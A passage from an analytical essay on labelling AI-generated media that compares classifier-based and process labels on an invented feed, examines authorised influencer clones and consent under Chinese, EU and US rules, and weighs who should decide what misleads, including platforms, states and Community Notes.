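The platform could try to find the misleading posts directly and put a harm label on them. Say its classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of all other posts. That is generous, given how detectors perform on edited images. Alternatively, the platform could put a process label on every AI post it recognises. If it recognises 61%, the share of test uploads that platforms labelled in September 2026, and misleading posts are as easy to recognise as harmless ones, the results are as follows:

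| | Harm label from a classifier | Process label on recognised AI posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a label | 58,500 | 122,000 |
| Labels on posts that could mislead | 9,000 | 6,100 |
| Labels on other posts | 49,500 | 115,900 |
| Share of labels on posts that could mislead | 15% | 5% |
| Misleading posts without a label | 1,000 | 3,900 |

The classifier misses only 1,000 misleading posts, but just 15% of its labels are right. It wrongly labels 5% of the 990,000 posts that aren't misleading, which produces 49,500 wrong labels, compared with 9,000 correct ones. For at least half of its labels to be right, it could wrongly label no more than about 0.9% of those 990,000 posts.

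Under the decision rule, labelling everything the classifier flags reduces total harm only if a missing label does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a mistaken one. In the flood example the ratio was 5. At that ratio, correct labels would prevent 450,000 units of harm and mistaken ones would cause 495,000, so the platform would do slightly better with no labels. It could improve the result by labelling only the highest-scoring posts or by sending flagged posts to reviewers.

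The 115,900 process labels on harmless AI posts are accurate, but they aren't needed to prevent deception. If each misleading post does 50 units of harm, process labels would prevent 305,000 units in total. They are worthwhile if each unnecessary label does less than about 2.6 units of harm, roughly a quarter of the harm from wrongly labelling a real flood. Research on entertainment suggests that the harm is that low for a funny video, but it may be higher for a true news story illustrated with AI.

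The weakness is that 3,900 misleading posts have no label. That number is probably too low, because people who intend to deceive avoid marking their posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on only 33% of deepfakes on risky subjects. If the same share of misleading posts were labelled, 6,700 would have no label.

The platform could also put a process label on every AI post it recognises and run the harm classifier only on those posts. With the same error rates, the classifier would correctly flag 5,490 posts and wrongly flag 5,795, so almost half its warnings would be right. The classifier would probably do worse in practice, because a harmless but realistic AI clip is much easier to mistake for a deceptive one than an ordinary family photograph is. The 3,900 unrecognised posts would still have no label.

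### Labels on everything

If all AI content carried a visible label, as some people want, viewers might stop noticing the labels. Irfan's *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* (2026) compares them to cookie banners, which many people now dismiss without reading. Viewers would then miss the label when it mattered most, for example during an election. In the invented feed, full labelling would put a notice on one in five posts, and 19 out of 20 of those notices would be on harmless posts, so viewers would have good reason to stop paying attention.

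The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly by analogy. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person only one post, so they could not test habituation, though they cite earlier research suggesting that labels become less effective with repetition. Some of their participants did not notice even the one label. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey still relied on labels when half of the 24 posts had one, but the typical session lasted ten minutes, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of years of scrolling. Irfan proposes that regulators require platforms to measure how many users can explain a label correctly and how many wrongly conclude that unlabelled content is authentic. Repeating those tests every year would also show whether the label was becoming less effective.

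Germani and Spitale object that visible labelling confuses AI origin with falsehood, so people may distrust a doctor's accurate AI animation of a disease. A single label also doesn't show how much of a work AI made. If an artist generates a first sketch and then paints over it, the watermark may survive and the finished work may get the same label as an untouched output. Heavier editing could erase the watermark, leaving no sign that AI was involved.

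The survey results support much of this, since people became more doubtful of true claims shown with labelled pictures. But Altay and Gilardi's participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", and the AI label's effect on headlines was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

Germani and Spitale would prefer a short note explaining what AI did and who checked the result, along with teaching people to judge evidence and spot manipulation. They still support hidden watermarks for tracking bots and other fully automated content. Their note would give readers more useful information than an "AI-generated" label, but they accept that it can't be written for billions of posts. It also depends on an honest uploader, so it does little about the invented flood. Length may also matter, since Helberger and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment in which a two-sentence disclosure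 produced the most trust and a five-sentence one produced less.

The simplest reply to both objections is that people want the labels. After using them in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 75.7% of participants wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% did not. In the five focus groups (18 people in total), most participants concluded that all AI images should be labelled because they could not agree on which ones were harmless. Most still favoured labels after discussing the errors. Readers may want labels even where the EU has decided they are unnecessary. Helberger and colleagues cite research in which news readers wanted to know about AI-written articles whether or not an editor had checked them.

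Germani and Spitale respond that people really want to know what kind of AI use took place, whether a quotation is real and whether an expert has checked the claims. They may be right, but that is as much an argument for better labels as for fewer. A stronger response is that people can want labels without using them well. The same people who asked for labels judged true claims less accurately when they saw them. Their preference is a good reason to tell viewers how content was made, but it is weak evidence that doing so will protect them.

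Supporters of full labelling can also argue that partial labelling causes the false trust in unlabelled posts. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend labelling as much AI content as possible, because each labelled fake is one fewer that benefits from that trust. But as coverage grows, people may have more reason to trust unlabelled posts, and a larger share of the remaining fakes will come from people who have worked to avoid detection.

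Visible labels on genuine pictures might reduce this false trust, much like the hidden records that California will require from new cameras. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding "Verified" labels to some true news headlines removed the extra trust that unlabelled ones had gained. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* also argues for labelling human-made content alongside AI content. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose metadata supports it. Such a label would help a witness whose real footage someone dismisses as AI. But it would also be accurate on the old flood photograph, and could make the false caption more convincing.

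## Consent and influencers who clone themselves

A witness with genuine footage may want a label, but an influencer who sells through an authorised clone may not, because it could put customers off. She might reasonably ask why synthetic clips of her own face, made with her permission, need a notice at all.

### How influencers use their clones

In 2024, AI avatars of Wang Xue'er, a 28-year-old Chinese livestreamer, were selling mooncakes on one shopping channel and a toaster on another at the same time. Feng (2024) reports in *In China, AI-generated avatars are making work easier for some online influencers* that Wang herself was in a studio, telling the avatars what to say in the next day's streams.

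Companies make such clones by recording someone's face, voice and movements and training a model on the recordings. The influencer or her staff supply a script, and software produces video of the clone performing it. Some systems also generate replies to viewers' comments. A clone can sell through the night, and several copies can appear on different channels at once.

On 15 June 2025, a clone of Luo Yonghao, one of China's best-known livestream hosts, sold goods on Baidu's shopping platform for more than six hours, trading jokes and gestures with a co-host's avatar. The stream drew over 13 million views and more than 55 million yuan ($7.66 million) in orders, according to TechNode's *Luo Yonghao's digital avatar draws over 13 million viewers* (2025). In several categories of electronics and food, the clone outsold Luo's in-person stream from May.

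The comparison with May probably overstates how well the clone sold. Its stream came three days before the 18 June shopping festival, one of the busiest sales periods of the Chinese year, and such order totals usually include goods that customers later return. The figures don't measure how many buyers knew that the host was synthetic. If most did, sellers have little reason to fear a prominent label. The stream predates China's current labelling rules, though the Deep Synthesis Provisions already applied.

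Other viewers have objected strongly to clones. Chen Yi-ru, a Taiwanese singer from the pop group Fahrenheit, moved into livestream sales in 2021 and sold 103 million yuan of goods within a month. During a 2023 stream, viewers began to suspect that they were watching a digital clone. The news site Sixth Tone reported that a visible label read "Authorized by Chen Yi-ru", with a smaller line underneath that read "For display purposes only, not a real person". Chen reportedly lost more than 7,000 followers, a modest number for a star of his fame, but the loss suggests that the small print had not adequately informed viewers.

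People often cite the stream as an early example of an influencer's AI clone, but industry insiders argued that it was pre-recorded footage of Chen himself. If they were right, both "not a real person" and an "AI-generated" label would have been false. Viewers had the same grievance in either case, because they thought Chen was selling to them live. An AI label addresses only one way of creating that impression.

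### The argument that consent is not enough

The case for labelling authorised clones is short:

1. Visible labels protect viewers from false beliefs.
2. The depicted person's consent does not change what viewers see, so it does not change what they believe.
3. Consent therefore does not remove the duty to label.

Most of the labelling rules in China and the EU exist to protect viewers, so an influencer who consents to being cloned can't waive that protection on their behalf. New York's performer law may instead be meant to protect actors' jobs, and performers' consent is plainly relevant to a rule that protects them.

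The second premise is true but proves less than it seems to. A licensed clip and a stolen one can be identical, so viewers will form the same beliefs about both, but a belief can be true of one clip and false of the other. Someone who watches an influencer's clone recommend a face cream will probably conclude that she approves of the advertisement. That is true if she read the script and signed a contract, but false if a stranger used her face without permission.

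An influencer's consent to being cloned doesn't change what viewers believe about a clip, but it can make a belief true, such as the belief that the influencer approved the message. To conclude that the clip doesn't mislead, we also need to know what else viewers believe about it and whether consent makes those beliefs true too.

### Four things a viewer may infer

Someone who sees a clone and takes it for the real person may draw four separate conclusions:

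- Likeness: the person really looks and sounds like this.
- Approval: the person agrees with the message.
- Presence: the person is there now, on the other side of the screen.
- Use: the person has used the product.

A clone's likeness to the influencer usually doesn't mislead, because the model learned from recordings of her. Skincare is an exception. The software generates the clone's skin too, so a fresh complexion after the cream goes on doesn't show that the cream works. Laura Protzmann, an attorney at the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, gives a similar example in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (2026). She warns that a replica can make people believe that a demonstration on someone's face reflects actual experience.

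When someone consents to a synthetic video of themselves, viewers are right to infer that the person approved it, but only as far as the consent goes. A lifestyle influencer has sued the underwear company EBY, alleging that she agreed to be a brand ambassador and that the company then used AI to make a video in which she appeared partially nude (Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*). The company may dispute her account, but the case illustrates that agreeing to represent a brand may not mean agreeing to a particular clip.

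The Chinese lawyer Huang Chunlin (2026), in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, advises retailers that an endorsement contract alone does not entitle them to build a digital copy of the endorser. He recommends that the authorisation specify the brands and products, the places and channels, the period, and whether the company may retrain the model or generate new content. The parties should also agree what happens to old clips and the model when the contract ends or the person withdraws consent. Otherwise a clone could keep recommending a product months after the influencer changed her mind, and viewers would have no way to tell.

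Approval is also harder when a clone answers questions live. An influencer can approve a script line by line, but software composes live replies on the spot, so at most she has approved the kind of thing it might say.

When a clone hosts what looks like a live stream on its own, the influencer only appears to be present. How much this matters is open to argument, since the mooncakes are the same whoever sells them. But a live host seems to be giving up her time, can hold the product up to the camera on request, and has to face the audience if she gets something wrong. When she says that only a few boxes are left, viewers may also feel pressure from a person who is watching them decide.

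Buyers are most likely to lose money by inferring that an influencer has used the product. The AI-made actress Fang Taozi became famous in China through a series that passed 200 million views, and brands paid more than 258,000 yuan (about $36,000) for any promotional video longer than a minute. In one, for a brand of contact lenses, she claimed "I wore them all day long" and said they had been comfortable throughout, according to Lingua Sinica, which covers Chinese-language media, although an AI-generated character could not have worn them.

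An avatar or virtual persona "by its very nature cannot have used a product", a vice president of the NAD told MediaPost in August 2026 (*As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice*). An invented character like Fang therefore has no experience of a product to report. An authorised clone is different because it represents a real woman, who may well have worn the lenses. If she did, the clone's sentence reports her experience and misleads nobody about the lenses. If she has licensed her face to forty brands and tried none of their products, the sentence is false despite her consent, which makes her partly responsible for it.

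Whether the four inferences hold depends on the kind of clip. The table covers clips where the influencer has authorised the clone and viewers think the clone is her.

| | Likeness | Approval | Presence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubbed lecture | True | True, if she trusts the translation | Rarely inferred, as people expect a recording | Does not arise |
| Scripted advert | True, unless the clone's face shows the product's effect | True, if the script stays within her contract | Rarely inferred | False if the advert implies use and she has not tried it |
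| Live sale | True, with the same exception | Uncertain if software writes the replies | False | False if she recommends goods from experience she does not have |
| Product review | True, with the same exception | True, if the verdict is hers | Rarely inferred | False unless she has tested the product |

Of the four, only the live sale is certain to mislead a viewer who doesn't know about the clone. The dubbed lecture may involve no false belief of these kinds. Whether the advert and the review mislead viewers depends on whether the influencer has tried the product, which an "AI-generated" label doesn't reveal.

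An influencer's consent to being cloned removes the reason for a label only if whether they approved is the one thing viewers could get wrong, and that is rarely true when the clone is selling goods.

### Whether authorised speech is the person's own

An influencer could reply that people have always spoken through others. Politicians read speeches their staff wrote, chief executives sign letters they did not draft, and actors are dubbed for foreign audiences. People don't expect labels on any of this, because the speaker has adopted the words. On this view, an influencer who has read and approved her clone's script is saying it herself, with the clone as her tool.

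She is right about approval. A script she has checked is as much hers as a speech is a politician's, and a label that led viewers to think otherwise would mislead them.

Ghostwriting is harmless for a reason that does not apply to every clone. Audiences know that politicians have speechwriters, so few people assume that a politician wrote a speech, but they do assume, correctly, that the politician delivered it. A clone removes the personal delivery that audiences still take for granted. Delivering the words in person also gives a speaker a last chance to refuse to say them, which an influencer who approved fifty scripts in an afternoon has mostly given up.

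This reply depends on what audiences expect, which can change. If everyone came to assume that an all-night sales host was a clone, nobody would infer that the person was present, and that reason for a label would disappear. The European Commission's guidelines allow for such a change, because content may not count as a deep fake if its likely audience doesn't expect it to be authentic. China's requirement for a continuous notice makes no such allowance. The suspicion and disappointment around Chen's stream suggest that viewers didn't yet assume this in 2023, and Luo's sales don't show whether they did by 2025.

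The objection is stronger for dubbing, and some rules already make exceptions for it. YouTube does not require creators to disclose that they cloned their own voice for dubbing, and New York's law exempts advertisements that use AI only to translate a real performer's words. In both cases a real person gave the performance, and the software puts it into another language.

The Commission counts the podcast with cloned presenters as a deep fake. The real presenters never had the conversation, whether or not they agreed to the cloning, whereas a lecturer who appears to speak Spanish did give the lecture, in English.

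A viewer of the lecture might still wrongly believe that the lecturer speaks Spanish or that the original recording was in Spanish. EU law could treat that as a false appearance of authenticity. A general AI label is probably not worth using to correct this belief. In the experiments on labelled posts, the label "AI-generated" made people less likely to believe true claims, and it could have the same effect on an accurate lecture about vaccines. The label "Voice translated by AI" would correct the mistake and cast less doubt on the lecturer's facts.

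### What the law requires of an authorised clone

China, the European Union and the United States all regulate authorised clones, but each focuses on a different belief that viewers might hold. Chinese rules mainly address whether a real host is present, European rules whether the recording is authentic, and American rules whether the endorsement is honest.

China's strictest binding rule applies to livestream sales. In December 2025 the market regulator, 国家市场监督管理总局, and the CAC issued regulations that require anyone who runs a sales stream with AI-generated images or video of people to continuously remind consumers that the content is AI-generated. The rule, Article 37, took effect on 1 February 2026 and has no exception for people who have agreed to be cloned. Continuous reminders make sense because viewers can join or leave a stream at any moment.

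Article 34 of the same regulations separately forbids hosts and operators from using AI to impersonate someone else in commercial promotion. An operator who has the influencer's permission therefore commits no impersonation, but must still give viewers the reminder.

The penalty for leaving out the reminder is light. Unless another law sets a heavier one, the regulator first orders the operator to correct the fault. It can then fine the operator between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan if they refuse or the breach is serious. The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of the value of the orders that Luo's clone took in one stream. Sellers who make false claims about the goods face separate penalties.

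Under Article 35 of the regulations, a person with some public influence who uses their own name or image to recommend someone else's goods is generally taking part in a commercial advertisement and has an endorser's duties under the Advertising Law. That law forbids endorsers to recommend products they have not used. Article 35 does not mention clones, but a licensed copy of a famous person's face is hard to describe as anything other than that person's image.

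Article 31 also fits clones poorly. It requires operators to correct a host's slips of the tongue on the spot, but the regulations define hosts as natural persons. An operator could argue that this duty doesn't cover clones, though a clone that misstates a dosage all night seems to need more supervision than a tired human. The general ban on misleading promotion would still apply.

On 3 April 2026 the CAC proposed draft measures on digital humans that would go further, and it took comments until 6 May. In *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, Tang (2026) describes digital humans under the draft as virtual figures that simulate human appearance. A conspicuous notice containing the words "digital human" would have to stay in the area where the figure appears from beginning to end. According to Huang, the duty in Article 13 would fall on the service provider, the platform and the business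 that uses the figure. A legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that advertisers would probably have to show the notice throughout and not just in fine print, which is where "not a real person" appeared on Chen's stream.

The draft would cover more than AI clones, because its definition includes figures that a real person controls, for example through motion capture. An influencer who spoke live through her own avatar and answered questions herself would also need the notice. Viewers who had learnt that "digital human" means no real person is present would then be wrong.

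Article 7 of the draft would require separate consent, after a full explanation, before anyone used a person's sensitive personal information to model a digital human. Huang tells retailers that their compliance checks should cover more than whether someone has signed an authorisation, because the labelling and advertising duties still apply.

The measures do not appear to be final. In August Chen Bing (2026), a competition-law scholar at Nankai University, still described them as a draft in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* and urged the authorities to bring them into effect soon. He praised the principle that whoever actually controls a digital human bears final responsibility for it. That principle would point to the company running a night-time stream, and perhaps away from an influencer who has only licensed her face to the company.

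Under guidelines of 7 September 2026 from China's Supreme People's Court, making or distributing a recognisable AI replica of someone without consent infringes that person's rights, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). Using the replica to spread false claims or damage a reputation can also bring liability. On this account, infringement doesn't depend on fooling anyone, so a prominent "AI-generated" label would be no defence.

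The court's guidelines and the labelling rules therefore address different wrongs. Permission from the person depicted protects a clone's maker against that person's claims, but the clone must still be labelled for the audience.

European law has no general exception for consent either. In the Commission's example, an avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff is a deep fake even if the chief executive approved every word. An influencer who regularly earns money from her account counts as a professional deployer, so she must label a deep fake of herself.

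The Commission waives hidden marking for a custom voice that helps a disabled person communicate, but not for other realistic imitations of a specific person's voice. Consent can't be the whole explanation, because an influencer may consent just as fully to a clone of her voice. The difference is probably that the disabled person chooses the words and takes part in the conversation, so listeners are right to infer that the person is present and approves of what is said. A mark could also make the person's ordinary speech look suspect. The exemption covers only assistive use, so it would not apply to a company that used the same voice to sell insurance.

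In the United States, New York's law leaves out recognisable clones, so a clone promoting skincare is mostly covered by the ordinary endorsement rules. Arnold & Porter's *Influencer Marketing Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) holds virtual endorsers to the same rules as human ones. They must disclose any connection to the seller, such as payment, that could affect how consumers see the endorsement. If an advertisement presents an endorser as a user of the product, the FTC's Endorsement Guides also require the endorser to be one when giving the endorsement.

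These rules would catch some deceptions that a Chinese reminder would not prevent. A clone could sell face cream under a permanent "AI-generated" notice while claiming that the cream cleared up the influencer's acne. If she has never used it, the advertisement is deceptive even though the notice is accurate. Protzmann likewise argues that some uses of a replica break advertising law even with the person's consent, and that labelling content as AI-generated can't make up for the lack of a real endorsement.

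She also warns advertisers that a virtual influencer cannot claim to be human and then rely on a disclosure to correct it. The NAD's influence is limited, though, because it is a self-regulatory body and advertisers comply with its decisions voluntarily. Endorsement rules also do little to ensure that an influencer is present in her own stream. If the influencer does use the cream and the stream discloses that the brand is paying her, a clone could probably sell it "live" without breaking those rules, unless her absence counted as a deception that mattered to buyers.

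### A face used without permission

In September 2026, Arielle Pardes reported in the Guardian that at least three sets of advertisements had used the face of Emily Schuman, who had not licensed it. Schuman runs the lifestyle blog Cupcakes and Cashmere and has more than 500,000 Instagram followers. SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026) retells Pardes's account.

One advertisement showed Schuman holding a vial of GLP-1 weight-loss medication for Gala, a telehealth company she had never heard of. It was built from a selfie she had taken in her car years earlier. Another showed a version of her with darker hair applying foundation for a cosmetics brand, and on TikTok generated images of her promoted a blood-testing company.

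Schuman's followers noticed the weight-loss drug advertisement before she did, because it did not fit the woman they knew. She and her manager then pressed Meta for weeks before it came down. The cosmetics advertisement was still circulating when the Guardian published its story.

If each of these advertisements had carried a large "AI-generated" label, viewers would have realised that she had not been filmed with the vial. They could still have believed that she had approved the picture and been paid for it, since other influencers do that with their clones. As authorised clones become more common, an AI label will be even weaker evidence that the person did not consent.

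Schuman wanted the advertisements to stop, and a label would not have stopped them either. Even a viewer who recognized the deception would have seen her face in a drug advertisement. Protection against that comes from laws on the use of a person's likeness, which in the United States vary by state and, as Protzmann notes, generally cover only commercial uses. The use of Schuman's likeness was commercial. Under the Chinese court's guidelines, using it without her consent would count as infringement, even without proof that a customer had believed the advertisement.

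A notice about consent would be more relevant than a notice about AI. The larger line on Chen's stream, "Authorized by Chen Yi-ru", was a notice of this kind. Alongside a legible notice that he was not there, it would have answered two of the questions a buyer might have, whether he was present and whether he had consented. But a fraudster can just as easily type "Authorized by Emily Schuman", so the words are useful only if the platform has checked with the person named.

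## Who should decide what misleads

Emily Schuman could have told any platform that asked whether she had licensed her face. Asking one person won't settle most questions about deception, so someone has to make a judgement. Developers, uploaders, platforms, the state and viewers could all do it, but they know different things and benefit from different mistakes.

| | Knows best | Often can't tell | May gain from a wrong decision | Who can correct it |
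|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether its own system made the file | The later caption and audience | Customers who want unmarked files | Regulators |
| Uploader | The purpose, and often whether the event happened | How strangers will read the post | Reach and income | The platform |
| Platform | The caption, the account's history and the audience | The origin of an unmarked file | Attention, advertising income, lower review costs | Appeals bodies, regulators, courts |
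| State | The law, and any evidence it can compel | Most posts, until someone complains | Less criticism of itself | Independent courts and voters, where they exist |
| Viewers | Local and specialist facts, if they pool them | Origin and purpose | A win for their own side | Other viewers |

### Developers and uploaders

A developer marks a file before anyone has written a caption, so it can't tell whether the post will deceive anyone. This also gives it little opportunity to favour one side of an argument. But it has a commercial interest in pleasing customers, many of whom dislike visible marks. According to OCPL, users in China found that some AI companies' watermark-removal services also strip the labels from those companies' own images, possibly through oversight.

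Uploaders know what their posts are for. A resident who fakes a mayor's announcement knows whether it is a joke, and a filmmaker knows whether a clip of a valley is meant as a music video or a weather report. Letting uploaders decide also fits the principle that speakers answer for what they say. But an honest declaration may lose them viewers, so whether they make one depends partly on what happens to people who don't.

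In March 2026, X introduced a penalty for creators in its revenue-sharing programme who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosure. They lose their payouts for 90 days, and repeat offenders lose them permanently, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). X relies on metadata and on notes written by viewers to find undisclosed videos.

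An invented example shows how well this could work. Suppose a creator posts one clip a day, and a label would halve a clip's earnings. Declaring that an ordinary clip is synthetic costs half a day's income, while hiding it risks 90 days' income. Declaring pays better if the chance of getting caught is above about 0.6%. Now suppose that a fake of a burning skyscraper would earn as much as 100 ordinary clips, and that the creator would keep what it had already earned if caught. Declaring it costs 50 days' income, so hiding that it is synthetic pays better unless the chance of getting caught is above 56%.

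The penalty therefore deters routine fakes much better than the few that reach millions of people. It does not affect accounts outside the programme, including any that a government or campaign pays directly.

### Platforms

A platform can judge a post as viewers see it and act within minutes. In the Haifa case, the context was suspicious even without a test for AI. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* records that the page presented itself as a news source but the person posting was in the Philippines, and that the caption mixed war headlines with unrelated hashtags. A developer or a court would not have had these clues readily available.

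The page was also eligible to earn money through Stars, a Meta programme in which viewers pay creators. Meta has a more direct financial interest in advertisements. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (2026) describes a Facebook page that ran 121 paid advertisements promoting five AI-generated videos between 20 February and 10 April 2026, just before Hungary's parliamentary election. Meta classified all 121 as political. A company that sells advertising to a campaign is poorly placed to judge whether the campaign misleads, although this case doesn't show that revenue influenced any decision.

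Commercial interest can also make a platform stricter, as it does at Rednote, which depends on human connection. But OCPL suggests that platforms whose revenue depends on traffic may tolerate more synthetic content. If so, a viewer's protection depends on which app they use.

Whether a video needs a label also depends on how each company words its test. Meta explained in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* that a fake video of a British politician did not merit a label because it seemed intended as comedy, and so was unlikely to pose the "particularly high risk" of deception that its test requires. Under the European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, the maker's intention doesn't matter.

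Another case concerned an eight-second video, apparently AI-made, of Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader, complaining about robocalls. Hundreds of users reported it, but Meta decided it needed no AI label, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026). The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026) told the Board that Meta's threshold was too high. It proposed an informative label wherever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. That standard would suit the Magyar video better, although "reasonable risk" and "significant part" would still leave Meta a lot of discretion.

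### The state

A government can impose one rule on every platform at once, which removes the competitive disadvantage that makes platforms reluctant to be stricter than their rivals. Courts can also compel evidence, hear both sides and publish their reasons, and voters can remove a government but not a company's policy team.

China has the common labelling duty, and its record shows the danger of selective enforcement. A ChinaTalk writer found that AI clips mocking foreign rivals tended to circulate without much trouble. They included videos of frustrated applicants for American work visas, videos of overweight American factory workers, and a supposed live recording of US soldiers arresting Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Political dissent of any kind was rare. The writer concluded that Beijing tolerates some unlabelled material when it serves the state's interests.

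This is one writer's impression, and plenty of unlabelled clips on Chinese apps have no political content. The contrast probably owes more to general censorship than to the labelling rules, since censors remove dissent before anyone considers a label. Still, officials who can choose which missing labels to punish can favour the state without declaring a false clip true. According to OCPL, regulators use periodic campaigns to keep non-compliance within a tolerable range, which leaves them that choice. China's broadcasting regulator both polices AI alterations of classic films and runs annual AI content competitions, so it promotes the industry it supervises.

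Democratic governments also have an interest in what counts as misleading. Governor Newsom condemned the parody of Kamala Harris before signing the law that Christopher Kohls challenged. But a federal judge blocked the law within weeks, and Chinese courts have no comparable power over national regulations.

A change of government can also change who decides what misleads. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, noted that Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, praised X's rule on war videos. She had earlier helped restrict travel to the United States for five people who research disinformation or help regulate platforms.

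### Viewers

Individual viewers are poor at judging whether a video is AI-generated. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), participants saw 18 real and 18 AI-generated videos and classified 60% correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They tended to call clips AI-generated, and often misjudged real footage of natural environments in this way. Viewers might therefore suspect the filmmaker's footage of the valley even if nobody had changed the sky.

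Groups do better than individuals at detecting AI-generated media. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) studied a Reddit forum whose members judge whether media are real. The group's overall view was right on 72% of the 285 posts whose submitters later revealed the answer. It missed 24 of 119 AI-made posts and called 55 of 166 real ones AI-generated. The odds of misjudging a real post rose by about 16% a month during the study.

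If a crowd made errors at the same rates on the invented feed of a million posts, 200,000 of them made by AI, it would correctly flag about 160,000 AI posts and wrongly flag about 265,000 others. The forum attracts difficult cases, so viewers would do better on ordinary family photographs. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) similarly found that pooling crowd workers' judgments of deepfakes tended to catch more manipulation but could add false positives.

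Through X's Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections to posts, usually with a source, and others rate them. These corrections are more useful than viewers' guesses about whether an image or video looks fake. X shows a note under the post only if people who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. This "bridging" rule makes it hard for one political camp to vote its own notes through, a protection that neither a platform's policy team nor a ministry offers.

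The drawback of Community Notes is that most notes never appear. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined about 424,000 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. X now lets AI accounts draft notes for human raters, and it showed 18.0% of those notes, compared with 8.9% of the notes people wrote. Most of the rest never received a verdict. When raters did reach one, it typically came about six hours after the note was written.

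Someone also has to write the note first, and AI-made material gets one later than misleadingly captioned footage does. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) analysed about 150,000 misleading posts with images or video that had at least one note.

| Type of post | Median wait for the first note | Posts on which a note reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image | 11.7 hours | 31% |
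| Image with a misleading caption | 9.4 hours | 28% |
| AI-generated video | 11.3 hours | 36% |
| Video with a misleading caption | 9.1 hours | 30% |

Raters therefore agree somewhat more often about AI material once someone has written a note on it. But they can also agree that a note is unhelpful, and the sample leaves out posts that never received one, so the share of misleading AI posts that viewers correct must be lower than the table suggests. Chrysidis and colleagues also cite an analysis that found no significant fall in engagement after X introduced notes across the platform, probably because the notes arrive too late.

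Silverman and Mantzarlis found 11 posts with unlabelled or misleading AI-made material about the Iran war in early 2026 on which X had shown a note. These posts had over 36 million views. Another 38 proposed notes, on posts with 47 million views, remained hidden. The count covers only the first days, so some of these notes may have appeared later. All the accounts with a displayed note had the paid subscription that makes them eligible for payouts.

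Agreement among raters also does not guarantee accuracy, and even an unapproved note can mislead. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that a draft note wrongly disputed footage of a "No Kings" protest. Most users could not see the note on X, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Good notes also often depend on professionals. Of the 49 notes in the Iran sample, 21 cited a fact-checking site.

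### Marks that need no ruling on truth

Anyone given the power to decide what misleads can abuse it, which is a strong argument for marking all AI-made media. If every AI-made clip carries the same mark, whether it comes from a dissident or a ministry, no official or company has to decide whether a satirist has gone too far or whether a flattering clip about factories is accurate. People who distrust both Meta and the government can therefore accept this rule.

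A rule that requires labels on all AI-made posts leaves less room for bias in principle, but someone still chooses where to enforce it. China requires a notice beside such posts whether or not they could confuse anyone, yet AI-made clips mocking the United States circulated without one.

People must also decide what counts as a material alteration. The tiny edit that made the Secret Service agents smile reversed the picture's meaning, while replacing the whole sky above the valley may change nothing important. Software can count the altered pixels, but that count doesn't determine which edit needs a label.

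Deciding how prominent to make a label involves a similar choice. A notice across the picture and a line in the description both disclose AI use, but far fewer people will see the line. A platform that shows prominent notices on political clips and hides those on advertisements has made an unannounced judgement about deception.

Someone has to decide which marks to trust. Elmas cites research in which attempts to remove or forge hidden fingerprints succeeded over 80% of the time when the attacker knew how the system worked. A platform that trusts signatures only from a few large companies may treat a small camera maker's genuine photographs as unverified, but one that trusts everyone's signatures will accept forgeries.

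These powers are narrower than the power to rule on truth. An independent expert can compare an edited file with the original or test a signature, but no test settles whether a satire is fair. The same infrastructure could later be used for broader judgements, however. A Chinese law article, *Logical Updating and Institutional Optimisation of Artificial Intelligence Generated Content Labeling System*, proposes that labels indicate whether content is true as well as where it came from, with a graded mark for quality. It would also make AI companies responsible for correcting false information. Readers might find such a label more helpful than "AI-generated", but it would give the companies, and whoever supervises them, the power to rule on truth, which universal marking was supposed to avoid.

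### Correcting a wrong label

The European Union has the most developed remedies. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must give users reasons for their moderation decisions and let them complain internally, and users can then go to a certified out-of-court body. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested through internal complaints. That is not a general error rate, because people are more likely to contest decisions they think are wrong.

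It is less settled how these rights apply to AI labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that neither the Act nor its public guidance explains how platforms should handle the risk of mislabelling. Sekwenz argues that users need to know which elements a platform considers generated and what the consequences are, and that they should be able to submit their own evidence. A filmmaker could then use the original valley footage to contest a label that implied AI had made the whole clip.

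Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes outside review in practice. The centre is free to users and covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. It made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

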